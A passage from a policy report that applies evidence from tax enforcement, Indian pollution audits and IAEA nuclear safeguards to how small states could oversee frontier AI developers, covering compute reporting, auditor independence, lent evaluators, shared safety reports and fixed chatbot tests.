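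Firms mostly corrected figures that nobody else had recorded. Among firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms, the letter raised by 1.33 percentage points the share that reported higher consumer sales than a year earlier. For sales to other firms, the rise was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Pomeranz concludes that firms had already been more honest about sales that the buyer also recorded.

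In a second experiment, the authority picked 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion and warned a random half of them about a coming audit. Because of delays and an earthquake, it audited only about 27% of the 5,600, but the audited firms' books identified 2,829 suppliers and customers. Suppliers of warned firms were about 4.3 percentage points more likely than suppliers of unwarned firms to pay more VAT than a year earlier, while the warnings had no significant effect on customers' payments. The warned firms had probably started to insist on receipts, which exposed their suppliers' sales.

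Most Chilean firms kept these records in handwritten books that officials saw only during an audit. So a state may not need a large database to benefit from third-party information, meaning information about a firm from someone it deals with. But it does need firms to believe they could be audited. The suspected evaders had left the same paper trail for years, and it had little effect on them until they received the warning. Pomeranz also doubts that an authority could keep sending such letters without doing more audits, since it would eventually lose credibility.

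### Ecuador: detection without consequences

Ecuador had better data than Chile but gained less from it. It had collected digital lists of firms' purchases since 2007. In 2011 and 2012, its tax authority added up the revenue that customers, banks and card companies had recorded for each firm and compared the total with the firm's tax return. It then emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported too little revenue, asking them to correct old returns.

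Carrillo and colleagues compared the firms' returns before and after the notices. The notices were not assigned at random, but firms that received none almost never changed their old returns, so the comparison is fairly convincing.

Between 11% and 19% of the notified firms filed a correction, depending on the tax year. Some emails never arrived, but most firms seem to have ignored the notice. The tax authority had chosen email to save money, but under Ecuadorian law it could prosecute a firm for failing to respond only if an official had delivered the notice by hand. Firms with a large discrepancy were about as likely to respond as those with a small one.

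The firms that corrected their revenue admitted little more than the authority already knew. They raised their reported revenue by 93 cents for every dollar of discrepancy when the notice included the authority's own figure, compared with only 36 cents when it gave no figure. Many of the firms that were given a figure matched it exactly. Firms also reported 96 cents of new costs for every dollar of new revenue, most often under "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to verify.

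On these averages, a firm with $100,000 of undeclared sales would declare $93,000 of them, along with about $89,000 of extra costs. Its taxable profit would rise by about $3,700 and its tax by less than $1,000.

Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reporting alone is unlikely to improve tax collection much in low-income economies. They think it could become useful as it covers more transactions and as authorities get better at checking the rest.

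A developer could do something similar with a compute threshold. Suppose it declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, but its cloud provider's records point to 1.2 × 10^25. The developer could accept the provider's total but claim that the difference was used for failed experiments and safety tests, which the EU doesn't count. Like Ecuador's tax officials, a small ministry could then verify the total but not the amount subtracted from it.

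The ministry should therefore ask the developer for a breakdown of all its chip-hours before revealing what the provider has reported. The Ecuadorian firms that weren't given a figure corrected less, but officials could have used the remaining gap to decide which of them to audit.

### Indonesia: more officials for the largest firms

Indonesia assigned more officials to each large firm. In 2007, its tax directorate moved the largest few hundred companies in each of 13 regions to an office that dealt only with them. A separate office in Jakarta handled the 200 largest in the country. These offices used the same tax rules, computer system and procedures as ordinary offices, and their staff had about the same experience.

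The difference was the workload. The special offices had one auditor and one account representative, the official responsible for contact with a firm, for every 17 to 26 companies. Ordinary offices had one of each for every 56 to 125 companies, and the same staff also handled hundreds or thousands of individual taxpayers.

Officials chose the companies mainly by size rather than at random, and nobody kept the spreadsheets they used. *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates* (Basri, Felix and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares the companies that moved with others in the same region that had similar revenue and tax payments in 2005. The two groups' payments had followed similar trends before the change.

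Over the next six years, the move raised the companies' tax payments by 127%, and the extra administration cost about 1.5% of the extra revenue. The government would have had to increase the top corporate income tax rate from 30% to 38% for every firm to collect as much additional corporate income tax. The officials may have happened to choose companies that were about to grow anyway, but that probably explains at most a small part of such a large effect.

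The companies reported more revenue, more costs and more employees, while their profit margins stayed about the same. This suggests that they had been keeping part of their business off the books. The effect after six years was 1.5 to 2.5 times as large as after two, although staffing had hardly changed. A donor that judged such an office on a two-year pilot would have badly underestimated its effect.

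Better records and procedures may achieve less without extra staff. Basri and colleagues cite a Brazilian programme that lent municipalities money for taxpayer registers, more efficient audits and simpler dealings with taxpayers. The programme brought in only about as much revenue as it cost.

In Spain, a national office supervises companies above a certain size. One study found that firms bunch just below the cut-off, and that those above it report a 20% larger tax base for VAT. AI developers would have the same incentive to stay just below a compute threshold, or to say that they had, so officials have another reason to question any figure slightly below it.

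At least 62 countries have an office for large taxpayers, so their governments already have staff who are used to dealing with big companies and their lawyers. If a government had to monitor ten frontier developers, one official could cover them all and still have fewer companies than an Indonesian account representative. That official could work in the large-taxpayer office and share its lawyers, but someone else would have to handle the technical questions.

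### Gujarat: auditors who don't depend on the factory

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories must commission an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays an auditor, who measures pollutants in the air and water on three visits and sends the results to the state's pollution board. The board is responsible for about 20,000 plants.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the board in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). A lottery put 233 of 473 plants near Ahmedabad and Surat under the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

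| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Who checks the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of them on unannounced visits |

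The old fee was less than the roughly 40,000 rupees that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost, so some auditors were probably writing down pollution levels without measuring them.

The researchers sent the engineering colleges to plants under the old system and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

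The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

The deterrence condition explains this well. When the board's own inspectors found pollution below 1.5 times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off in under 10% of cases. When they found pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Only the worst polluters therefore had much to lose from an honest audit.

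The trial tested the parts of the new system together, so it can't show which mattered most. The auditors' reported pollution levels jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Higher fees alone would probably have done little, because an auditor could have kept the money and gone on inventing numbers. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, tentatively, that its benefits were worth $7,300. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges might start to collude with the auditors.

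Bills such as Kenya's and Nigeria's provide for accredited AI auditors. If each company hires its own, accreditation may not keep the auditors honest, since Gujarat's auditors could also lose their official certificates for false reports. A regulator could instead charge companies a fixed fee, put the money in a fund and assign the auditors itself.

Rechecking something like the 300-prompt Swahili scam test would be cheap. A second pair of readers could mark a random fifth of the saved replies in six working hours, which would cost $120 at the wages assumed for that test. The regulator should also rerun some of the prompts, in case the auditor invented the replies.

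### Choosing whom to inspect

A second experiment in Gujarat suggests that a ministry that gets money for more inspectors will waste much of it if it spreads their visits evenly for the sake of fairness.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the same pollution board to double the rate of inspections at randomly chosen plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, 481 of the 960 plants received extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. Each team consisted of an environmental engineer and a scientist from the board.

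Doubling the number of inspections made the plants only slightly more compliant. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the extra visits were assigned at random and so were poorly targeted. When the board's officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In the researchers' simulations, inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the small effect of the extra visits.

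Violations were also too common for the board to pursue them all. According to Sudarshan (2023), about 35% of the plants researchers tested in Ahmedabad and Surat exceeded the legal limits. In neighbouring Maharashtra, officials ran over 13,200 tests and found violations in more than half. Random inspections in such places will often find violations that the regulator has no time to punish.

Discretion lets officials avoid inspecting their friends. The board's officials did well on average, but they had poor information about pollution, and officials elsewhere may be more corrupt. A ministry could let inspectors choose most of their visits and select the rest at random. The random visits would show whether inspectors were missing a type of company, and would give every company some chance of being inspected.

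Letters can serve the same purpose at lower cost. In *Randomized Tax Enforcement Messages*, Marshall and Pomeranz (2013) propose sending warnings to randomly chosen taxpayers and using the response to plan audits. If one group pays much more after a warning, it was probably evading more.

This would suit a country with too few inspectors to visit all the local organisations that use AI. The ministry could write to a random sample of banks, clinics and employers, warning them of possible inspections and asking them to report any AI failures. If clinics that got the letter reported many more failures than clinics that didn't, while banks that got it reported no more than before, the inspectors should start with the clinics.

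### How much of this applies to frontier AI

All of these places already had a working authority with trained staff, and Chile's tax administration was strong. The experiments are therefore good evidence about governments with too few officials, but not about those with hardly any, because a country without a functioning tax office could not copy Indonesia's.

For governments that do have one, it helps that frontier developers are few and large. The Indonesian result suggests assigning one official to the same small group of companies for years. But Indonesian account representatives could call a company in for a meeting or visit its premises, and they had auditors in the same building. An official in a small country may have only an email address for a developer in California. That is closer to the position of Ecuador, where over 80% of firms did not respond as asked.

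Third-party information will be harder to get for AI than for VAT, where the buyer gains by recording the sale. Nobody gains by telling a government how much computation a developer has used, so chip sellers and cloud companies will report it only if a law makes them.

Tax deductions already provide one useful record. A developer that rents chips wants to deduct the bill from its taxable profit, so it has no reason to hide the payment from its tax office. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the 6.9 million H100-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million. A tax official could search for local companies with cloud bills near that size, using a lower threshold for newer chips that do more computation per dollar. This would not reveal what a company had used the chips for, and it would miss foreign developers, who deduct their costs at home.

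Gujarat's auditors also had something definite to measure. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney within a few days should get similar readings, so a large difference is evidence of carelessness or fraud. But honest teams could easily disagree about whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, because they might use different prompts or one might be better at getting around the model's safeguards. A regulator that paid for accuracy would first need to know the right answer. The Gujarat method therefore suits chip counts and narrow tests with written marking rules much better than judgements about the most serious dangers.

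A central fund would not make AI auditors fully independent either. A factory in Gujarat had to let the assigned auditor in, but most AI developers can still refuse an evaluator access. Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers, such as METR, may hesitate to publish something that would lead a developer to deny it access to the next model. A state that wants to assign auditors needs a legal right of access as well as a fund, and it probably won't get that right for a foreign developer's unreleased models.

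Small countries are at their weakest when imposing penalties. Suppose a developer earns $5 million a year in one of them and expects to gain $50 million worldwide by breaking a rule. The threat of losing a year's revenue there will not stop it, even if it is certain that the government will act. Fines are also a poor safeguard against irreversible harm. Although a tax office can collect unpaid tax years later, no regulator can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

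The same threat can be enough to enforce a cheap duty. If the developer thinks there is a 1% chance of losing the $5 million, its expected loss is $50,000. That is more than the roughly $31,000 that a year of quarterly tests in three local languages would cost, and far more than the cost of forwarding a safety report it has already written for the European Commission. A small state can therefore expect to enforce duties of this kind, as long as it follows up when a company doesn't reply.

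## The record of international help with tax enforcement

Tax offices in small countries have long faced the problem that an AI regulator there would face. The company they want to question belongs to a foreign group, keeps many of its records abroad, and may spend more on lawyers for one dispute than they spend on their audit team.

Such groups can move profits out of a country through transfer pricing, which means setting prices for trade between companies with the same owner. Suppose a mine sells ore worth $100 million to a sister company in a low-tax country for $80 million. The mine's host country loses $20 million of taxable profit and, at a 30% rate, $6 million of tax. Most countries require companies to use the price an unrelated buyer would have paid, but an auditor has to work out that price, and the company knows the market much better.

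### Foreign auditors on live cases

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the UN Development Programme launched Tax Inspectors Without Borders in 2015. It sends experienced auditors to work beside local officials on real cases, usually over 18 to 24 months. The auditors make short visits and advise remotely in between. They promise to keep taxpayers' information secret, and the local authority stays in charge of the audit.

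In Lesotho, an expert made one visit in 2025 and otherwise helped online with six audits, some of which have already produced a tax bill, according to OECD/UNDP's *Tax Inspectors Without Borders Annual Report* (2026). In Seychelles, twelve local auditors completed 20 cases in under two years and issued the country's first transfer pricing assessment. (An assessment is the authority's formal claim that a company owes tax.)

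Foreign experts can also provide evidence from their own countries. In Eswatini, South African experts helped investigate suspected tax crimes, and South Africa's tax authority could confirm whether invoices from South African suppliers were genuine. Five investigations went to prosecutors in 2025. The estimated tax at stake was $6.14 million, but officials had so far frozen or seized assets worth only $108,477.

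By the end of 2025, the initiative had supported 165 programmes in 71 jurisdictions, with these reported results:

| Region | Programmes | Tax assessed | Tax collected | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 96 | $5.45 billion | $2.20 billion | 40% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 22 | $1.00 billion | $318 million | 32% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | $334 million | $79 million | 24% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 24 | $880 million | $122 million | 14% |
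| Total | 165 | $7.67 billion | $2.72 billion | 35% |

OECD/UNDP put the return at $125 for every dollar invested. If that refers to tax collected, the initiative has cost about $22 million, or $130,000 per programme. The ratio is probably rough, since the previous year's report gave the same ratio when collections stood at $2.40 billion, and some donors contribute in kind. But even if nine tenths of the money would have been collected anyway, the return would still be more than twelve to one.

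### Who earned the money?

The totals cover revenue from the supported programmes, including money from work done with partner organisations, so they don't show how much the local auditors would have collected by themselves.

A few large cases can also dominate the totals. Mongolia's first transfer pricing audit led to an assessment of $228 million, more than a fifth of all the tax assessed in Asia and the Pacific. Georgia's programmes contributed to assessments of $40.0 million from 2018, but the authority had collected only $4.4 million of that, according to OECD/UNDP's *Tax Inspectors Without Borders* (2025), a review of the first ten years. Part of such a gap arises because collection takes time. A company may also be able to deduct losses from earlier years, so that it owes less than the assessment suggests.

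The African Tax Administration Forum (ATAF), a partner in all the African programmes, reports that audits it supported led to $685.8 million in collected tax in 2025 (ATAF 2026). The African total for Tax Inspectors Without Borders rose by about $290 million that year. The two sets of audits may overlap, so adding the figures together could count some revenue twice.

Self-selection is harder to correct for. A government has to ask for the experts, and one that is willing to open its files to foreigners and confront its largest taxpayers might have raised more tax even without their help. A stocktake by TIWB's senior adviser found that the initiative accepted most requests and that much of the demand came from countries that had already taken part (TIWB 2020). About 40 poorer countries were not participating. The programme records therefore provide good evidence of what willing tax authorities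 can do with help, but little evidence about authorities too weak or uninterested to apply.

*Transfer pricing audit trainings in the Global South* (Laudage Teles, 2023) provides the best outside evidence. It estimates the effect of programmes in 29 countries on corporate tax revenue. It finds no effect before the programmes started, which makes it less likely that the experts went to countries whose revenue was already rising. According to OECD/UNDP's summary of the results, there was no visible effect after three years, but corporate tax revenue was 19–21% higher after five to six years. The delay is plausible because an audit takes about 35 months to close. Programmes with seven or fewer audits raised more revenue than those with more audits.

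An increase of a fifth is surprisingly large. In a country that collects $500 million a year in corporate tax, it would bring in $100 million a year, whereas the average programme reports about $16 million in total. Most of the effect would have to come from unaudited companies that started to declare more. In Colombia, Laudage Teles found that multinationals' declared profits and effective tax rates rose relative to those of domestic firms, as one would expect if the audits had discouraged profit shifting. But a government that invites foreign auditors may also tighten its rules for multinationals at the same time, and this comparison can't fully separate the two effects.

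### Did the skills stay?

Some countries that received help clearly developed their own expertise. Georgia's transfer pricing team grew from four auditors in 2018 to thirteen in 2024. Egypt received its first experts in 2017 and began providing its own in 2025. One Peruvian official who learned from the visiting auditors in the early years now does the same job for other countries.

Elsewhere, trained officials left their jobs. In an independent evaluation that the OECD commissioned in 2024, the consultancy SEO Amsterdam Economics judged the help effective but hard to sustain because of high staff turnover. Some officials move to the private sector, where they may advise the companies they used to audit. Tax Inspectors Without Borders now encourages governments to adopt retention policies, but it can't raise officials' salaries itself.

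Nobody knows how common each outcome is. The 2020 stocktake called the aim of building audit capacity "partially achieved" and recommended a system to test whether officials had learned anything. Five years later, OECD/UNDP still said the initiative needed better tools for measuring capacity.

### Lending evaluators

The AI counterpart would be an evaluator from an established institute who spends a few weeks a year working on a real case with a regulator in, say, Nairobi. The local team would choose the question and sign the report, while the visitor would check the test design and help answer the developer's objections. The tax record suggests planning for at least five years and starting with a handful of cases. It also suggests training several people at once, because AI companies can probably outbid a ministry for anyone who becomes good at the job.

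Tax auditors can usually demand the books of a local subsidiary by law, so a visiting expert has records to examine on the first day. AI evaluators would lack both the local subsidiary and the legal power, and a visiting evaluator would have only an ordinary chatbot account unless the developer agreed to more access. An evaluator from the developer's home country might get further, as the South Africans did when they could check South African invoices.

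Tax audits also bring in money, which gives a finance minister a reason to keep the team when the donors leave. An AI evaluation team brings in no money in most years, and its successes are frauds that didn't happen, which are hard to see. Donors should therefore expect to pay for longer, or ask the host government to commit to paying salaries before the first visit.

Finding enough experts would be a problem too. In 2020, Tax Inspectors Without Borders could draw on 16 partner administrations and a roster of 52 experts, which it called insufficient, with a particular shortage of Spanish, French and Portuguese speakers. It now has 32 partners and a roster of 189. Countries have employed tax auditors for generations, but few governments have any frontier AI evaluators to lend.

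### Bank data from abroad

Auditors lent by other countries can't examine a foreign account they don't know about. Under a standard the OECD developed in 2014, banks identify accounts held by foreign residents and report them every year to their own tax authority, which sends the data to the country where the account holder lives. If a Ugandan resident has money in a Jersey bank, Uganda's tax authority can learn of it without asking.

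A government has to prepare a good deal before it can receive the first file. OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) describes the requirements:

- a domestic law that makes banks collect and report the data
- a treaty that permits the exchange, and an agreement on the details
- a computer system that can take in the banks' reports and send them abroad
- an assessment of whether the authority can keep foreign data confidential, with any serious faults corrected.

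The assessments continue after the exchanges begin. Curaçao sent data to 78 partners in 2024, then suspended its exchanges in 2025 while it reviewed its safeguards.

OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025* (2026) reports that 54 of the 129 jurisdictions committed to automatic exchange are developing countries, and that 41 of these have started. Most are middle-income countries. Only two of the 122 jurisdictions in the OECD's table of exchanges, Rwanda and Uganda, were low-income under the World Bank's 2025 classification, and both started in 2025, eight years after the first exchanges. None of the five countries due to join in 2026 or 2027 was low-income.

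*EOI in Africa*, by the campaign group Global Alliance for Tax Justice, argues that the confidentiality tests for entry shut many African states out of the data they most need. It adds that rich countries can decline to exchange with a particular state by citing concerns they don't apply consistently. There is a good reason for the tests, since a leaked list of wealthy people's accounts would help kidnappers and governments looking for opponents to harass. But a poor state also has to build a system for reporting foreigners' accounts, of which it may have few, before it can learn about its residents' accounts abroad. That requirement seems hard to justify for the poorest countries.

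The United States has not joined the standard. It receives data on Americans' foreign accounts under its own agreements, which only acknowledge that it should reach an equal level of exchange. Global Alliance for Tax Justice cites an index in which the United States accounts for almost a quarter of the world's financial secrecy. A country can therefore pass every test and still miss a large source.

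### Using what arrives

Developing countries received information on 53 million accounts worth €2.7 trillion, almost two and a half times as many accounts as they reported to others, according to Regfollower (2026). They identified about €2.8 billion in extra revenue in 2024 through all forms of information exchange, or roughly one euro for every thousand in the reported accounts. The low ratio doesn't by itself show failure, because many account holders have declared their money and governments usually tax the income from an account, not the balance.

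Automatic exchange of tax information brought in over €275 million in Africa in 2024, according to the Seychelles Revenue Commission's *African countries continued to strengthen domestic resource mobilisation through enhanced tax transparency*. Specific requests to other governments and offshore investigations added about €123 million. In 2025, African countries identified €417 million in total, according to Orbitax's *OECD Report Finds Progress on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax* (2026).

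These sums include money from voluntary disclosure, in which people declare hidden accounts before the tax authority pursues them. Like the Chilean firms that paid more after a warning letter, these people may be reacting to what officials might know. A government can therefore benefit before it has analysed any data, though presumably only for a time. The sums are also self-reported, and some of the revenue identified may not have been collected.

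Saint Lucia met its obligations to other governments long before it could make much use of the data it received. It began exchanging data in 2018 and sent data to 81 partners in 2025. That year, two experts from India were still helping its officials clean and sort the incoming data. The officials had matched several cases to ongoing audits by eye, but their new audit questionnaire was unfinished.

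Nigeria is far larger but had a related problem. It started exchanging tax data in 2020 and got help from India, Türkiye and the United Kingdom in 2025 to use the data better. *From Commitment to Effective Utilisation*, a working paper by Bala and Hamza (2026), describes Nigeria's federal tax system as short of resources, with large differences in capacity between its parts. They propose that a future UN tax convention should treat effective use of the data as a duty of best efforts that depends on a country's circumstances, and they want cheaper systems for poorer countries.

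Governments also exchange company data. A large multinational reports its profits, taxes and employees in each country to its home tax authority, which passes the report to other countries where the group operates. An auditor in Lima who sees huge profits in a subsidiary with three employees has good reason to look further. But the report can't prove that a price charged within the group was wrong. Peru also needed help from Mexico and the United Kingdom before its officials began using such data in audits.

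### Sharing developers' reports

The AI equivalent would be a safety report that a developer files once, with the European Commission or its home government, and that other governments then receive automatically. A country would again need a secrecy law, secure storage and a named office for the reports. Ten developers filing four reports a year each would produce only 40 documents, which two people could read without the matching software that bank data requires.

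Confidentiality should also be easier to protect with AI safety reports than with bank records, which are useless to a tax office without the account holder's name. An editor could remove dangerous biological details from a safety report and leave the model's version, the test dates and the languages tested, which are most of what a small ministry can use. Governments could send this edited report to every participating state and the full text only to those that pass a security assessment. Low-income countries might not have waited eight years if the bank-data scheme had offered something similar.

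A small state should not have to provide as much as it receives, because it has no frontier developer to report on. It could be asked to send incident reports instead. The gap in what the United States shares would probably be worse than in banking, since the US government could decline to pass on what American developers file.

### A fixed return in place of an argument

Even with good data, a transfer pricing case can turn into a long dispute about which independent companies make a fair comparison. Regfollower reports that African tax authorities have trouble finding comparable companies and that interest in simpler methods is growing in the region. The OECD's main answer is Amount B, published in 2024 and available for governments to adopt since 2025.

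Amount B applies to companies that buy goods from their own group and do routine wholesale distribution. The auditor uses a table to find the profit the distributor should earn, and no longer looks for comparable companies. That profit is generally between 1.5% and 5.5% of sales, depending on the distributor's industry and on how large its assets and operating costs are relative to its sales. Adjustments can change the result, including one for some countries with little local data.

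Suppose a local company sells $50 million worth of phones for its foreign parent and declares a profit of $250,000. The table gives a return of 3%. The authority thinks a full audit could establish 5%, if it won on every point:

| Method | Profit as a share of sales | Taxable profit | Tax at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own figure | 0.5% | $250,000 | $75,000 |
| Amount B | 3% | $1,500,000 | $450,000 |
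| A fully successful audit | 5% | $2,500,000 | $750,000 |

The audit could bring in the most, but a weak authority may lose. If it has a 20% chance of winning everything and otherwise has to accept the company's figure, it can expect 0.2 × $750,000 + 0.8 × $75,000, or $210,000. The fixed return gives it more than twice as much without auditing the price. On these figures, the authority should prefer the audit only if its chance of winning is above 56%, and that threshold rises once it counts the cost of the auditors.

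A strong tax authority would lose money under the same rule. A weak one would too if it let companies choose whether to apply the rule, as Amount B allows. A distributor that expected an audit to establish a 5% margin would choose the rule's 3% and save $300,000 in tax, while one that could defend a 1% margin would decline the rule. A low-capacity state that adopts the rule should therefore make it compulsory.

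Amount B also excludes commodities, services and digital goods, so a mine that underprices its ore would still need a full audit, as would Mongolia's $228 million case. For countries that depend on mining, Amount B covers the smaller problem, though it could free auditors to work on mining cases.

### Who writes the rules

The OECD calculated the returns in the table from company accounts around the world, but few of those accounts come from poor countries. If distributors in Africa typically earn more than the table's returns, African governments will collect too little tax, and they have less data than other governments to prove it.

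More than 140 jurisdictions take part, formally as equals, in the forum that negotiated Amount B. Critics say that the OECD's staff in Paris prepare the proposals and that a small finance ministry can't follow dozens of technical drafts. African governments led a campaign to move the work to the UN, where they have more votes. In December 2024, the General Assembly agreed to negotiate a framework convention on tax, with a text due in 2027. The United States left the talks in February 2025.

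Defenders of the OECD process point out that a tax rule works best when the countries where multinationals have their headquarters accept it. Otherwise two governments may tax the same profit, and the company will contest the weaker government's claim. A UN majority can adopt a convention without the headquarters countries but can't make them join. The objection is serious, though it amounts to saying that rich countries should keep a veto because they would otherwise refuse to cooperate.

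The OECD also writes some of the tax rules that it helps countries enforce. OECD/UNDP say that the programmes of Tax Inspectors Without Borders are aligned with the OECD's wider work on tax standards, and that this work reinforces the programmes. When North Macedonia adopted the OECD-designed global minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, an OECD expert trained 19 officials for four days and another expert helped the finance ministry draft bylaws and tax forms. The help was useful, but the country needed it because the rule was too complicated for its officials to apply alone. Advisers are also unlikely to recommend that a country ignore a rule written by the organisation that sent them.

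A fixed AI test would raise the same questions. Suppose several governments agree that a chatbot passes if it writes no usable scam message in response to 300 set prompts. An official could apply that test without deciding what counts as safe. But a chatbot that fails on one prompt in a thousand would have a 26% chance of failing the test. If the governments allowed one failure, that chance would fall to about 4%, but a chatbot that fails ten times as often would pass 20% of the time, up from 5%. Somebody has to choose the pass mark, and any choice, like the 3% return, will be unfair to some companies and generous to others.

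Developers can also train a model on a published test, so a fixed AI test would stop being useful much sooner than a fixed profit margin. The governments would have to keep the prompts secret and replace them regularly. The prompts should come from the countries that use the results, as with the Swahili test. Experts would still have to judge the most dangerous abilities, just as the mine still needs an audit.

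## The record of nuclear safeguards in small states

Almost every state has a treaty duty to accept nuclear safeguards, including states that have never had a reactor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges every member without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it is not diverting nuclear material to bombs. By mid-2025, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

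About half of small states have so little nuclear material that the IAEA excuses them from most of the paperwork. People who want an international body for AI often use the IAEA as their model, and this exemption is the most relevant part of that model for a state without a large computing cluster.

### Who counts and who checks

According to a tutorial from NTI, an American non-profit, a national authority measures the nuclear material that the country receives, produces, ships or loses, and reports the totals to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors then compare the reports with what they find on site.

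Suppose a research reactor starts the year with 5.0 kg of enriched uranium, receives 1.2 kg and ships 0.7 kg abroad. Its books should show 5.5 kg. If inspectors measure 5.46 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing 40 grams.

Exporting countries also report their shipments, so the IAEA can compare two governments' accounts of the same delivery. Tax officials in Chile could similarly check a mill's sales against a bakery's receipts.

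An ordinary safeguards agreement mainly gives inspectors access to sites the state has declared. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and requires the state to report more about its research, mines and trade. By mid-2025, 144 states had one in force.

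The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to obtain enough material for a bomb by each plausible route, and checks the shorter routes more often and more intensively. It classes routes as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Most were probably in a minority of countries, since the IAEA had equipment in only 59 states that summer.

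### The small quantities protocol

The exemption is a short text called the small quantities protocol, which a state attaches to its safeguards agreement. To qualify, the whole country must stay below all of these limits, which come from the IAEA's model agreement:

- one kilogram of special fissionable material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium
- ten tonnes of natural uranium, including depleted uranium with more than 0.5% uranium-235
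- twenty tonnes of depleted uranium with 0.5% or less
- twenty tonnes of thorium.

Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. The one-kilogram limit takes account of the enrichment, because a kilogram of reactor fuel is much less useful to a bomb-maker than a kilogram of plutonium:

counted weight = weight × enrichment (at 20% or above)

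counted weight = weight × 5 × enrichment² (below 20%)

A country could therefore hold about 1.1 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which is suitable for weapons, or 125 kg of power-reactor fuel enriched to 4%.

The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kg of plutonium, so a state at the limit has an eighth of what it would need. The limit for natural uranium leaves no such margin, because ten tonnes could yield enough material for one bomb. But that would require an enrichment plant or a suitable reactor, so a state also loses the exemption if it has any amount of nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor.

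The original small quantities protocol, from 1974, suspended nearly all of the detailed duties. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022) point out in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* that the IAEA had no means of checking whether a state qualified, because the state did not have to send a first inventory of its material and the IAEA could not inspect. The IAEA granted the exemption unless it already had information that cast doubt on the state's eligibility.

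The IAEA's board revised the text on 20 September 2005. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards handbook lists the main changes, which look like this beside the original:

| | 1974 text | 2005 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who is excluded | States above the limits or with nuclear material in a facility | Also states that have built or planned a facility |
| First inventory | Suspended | Required |
| Notice of a new facility | Six months before nuclear material arrives | As soon as the government decides to build or authorises it |
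| Inspections | Suspended | Allowed, to check the inventory or resolve doubts |
| Detailed accounting rules | Mostly suspended | Mostly suspended |

A reactor takes years to build, so the earlier notice gives inspectors years to prepare instead of months. It also requires almost no work from an honest government, since a ministry that has just approved a reactor only has to send a letter.

### Twenty years to replace a text

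At the end of June 2025, 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 still had the original. Guinea and Somalia have brought safeguards agreements into force since then, so the number with the revised protocol is probably slightly higher now.

The IAEA cannot change a state's protocol on its own, because each government has to agree in an exchange of letters. In 2020, fifteen years after the revision, Director General Rafael Grossi wrote to the 31 states that still had the old text and asked them to replace it. In the year to June 2025, Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia did so.

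The IAEA also puts mild pressure on the rest by withholding its annual conclusion on whether it found all the nuclear material in a country in peaceful use. It no longer draws this conclusion for any state with the original protocol. For 2024, it drew conclusions for 175 of 190 states, and the other 15 all had the original protocol. In June 2026 it was still withholding conclusions from the states that remained, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). A government with no plans to import reactor fuel can do without a conclusion, which may be why some have waited so long.

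These delays show that a treaty loophole can take more than twenty years to close if every member has to consent separately. An AI treaty would avoid this problem if its exemptions expired every five years and states could renew them only on the latest terms.

Somalia shows how little capacity a state needs to join the safeguards system. It brought its safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol into force in 2026, after decades of civil war and more than half a century after it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its government can name an authority and send a report, but it cannot guarantee an inspector's safety, or even access, in districts it does not control.

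### What a minimal authority does

Saint Vincent and the Grenadines has about 100,000 people and no reactor. It replaced its old protocol and brought an Additional Protocol into force in the same twelve months. Its duties are now typical of the smallest states.

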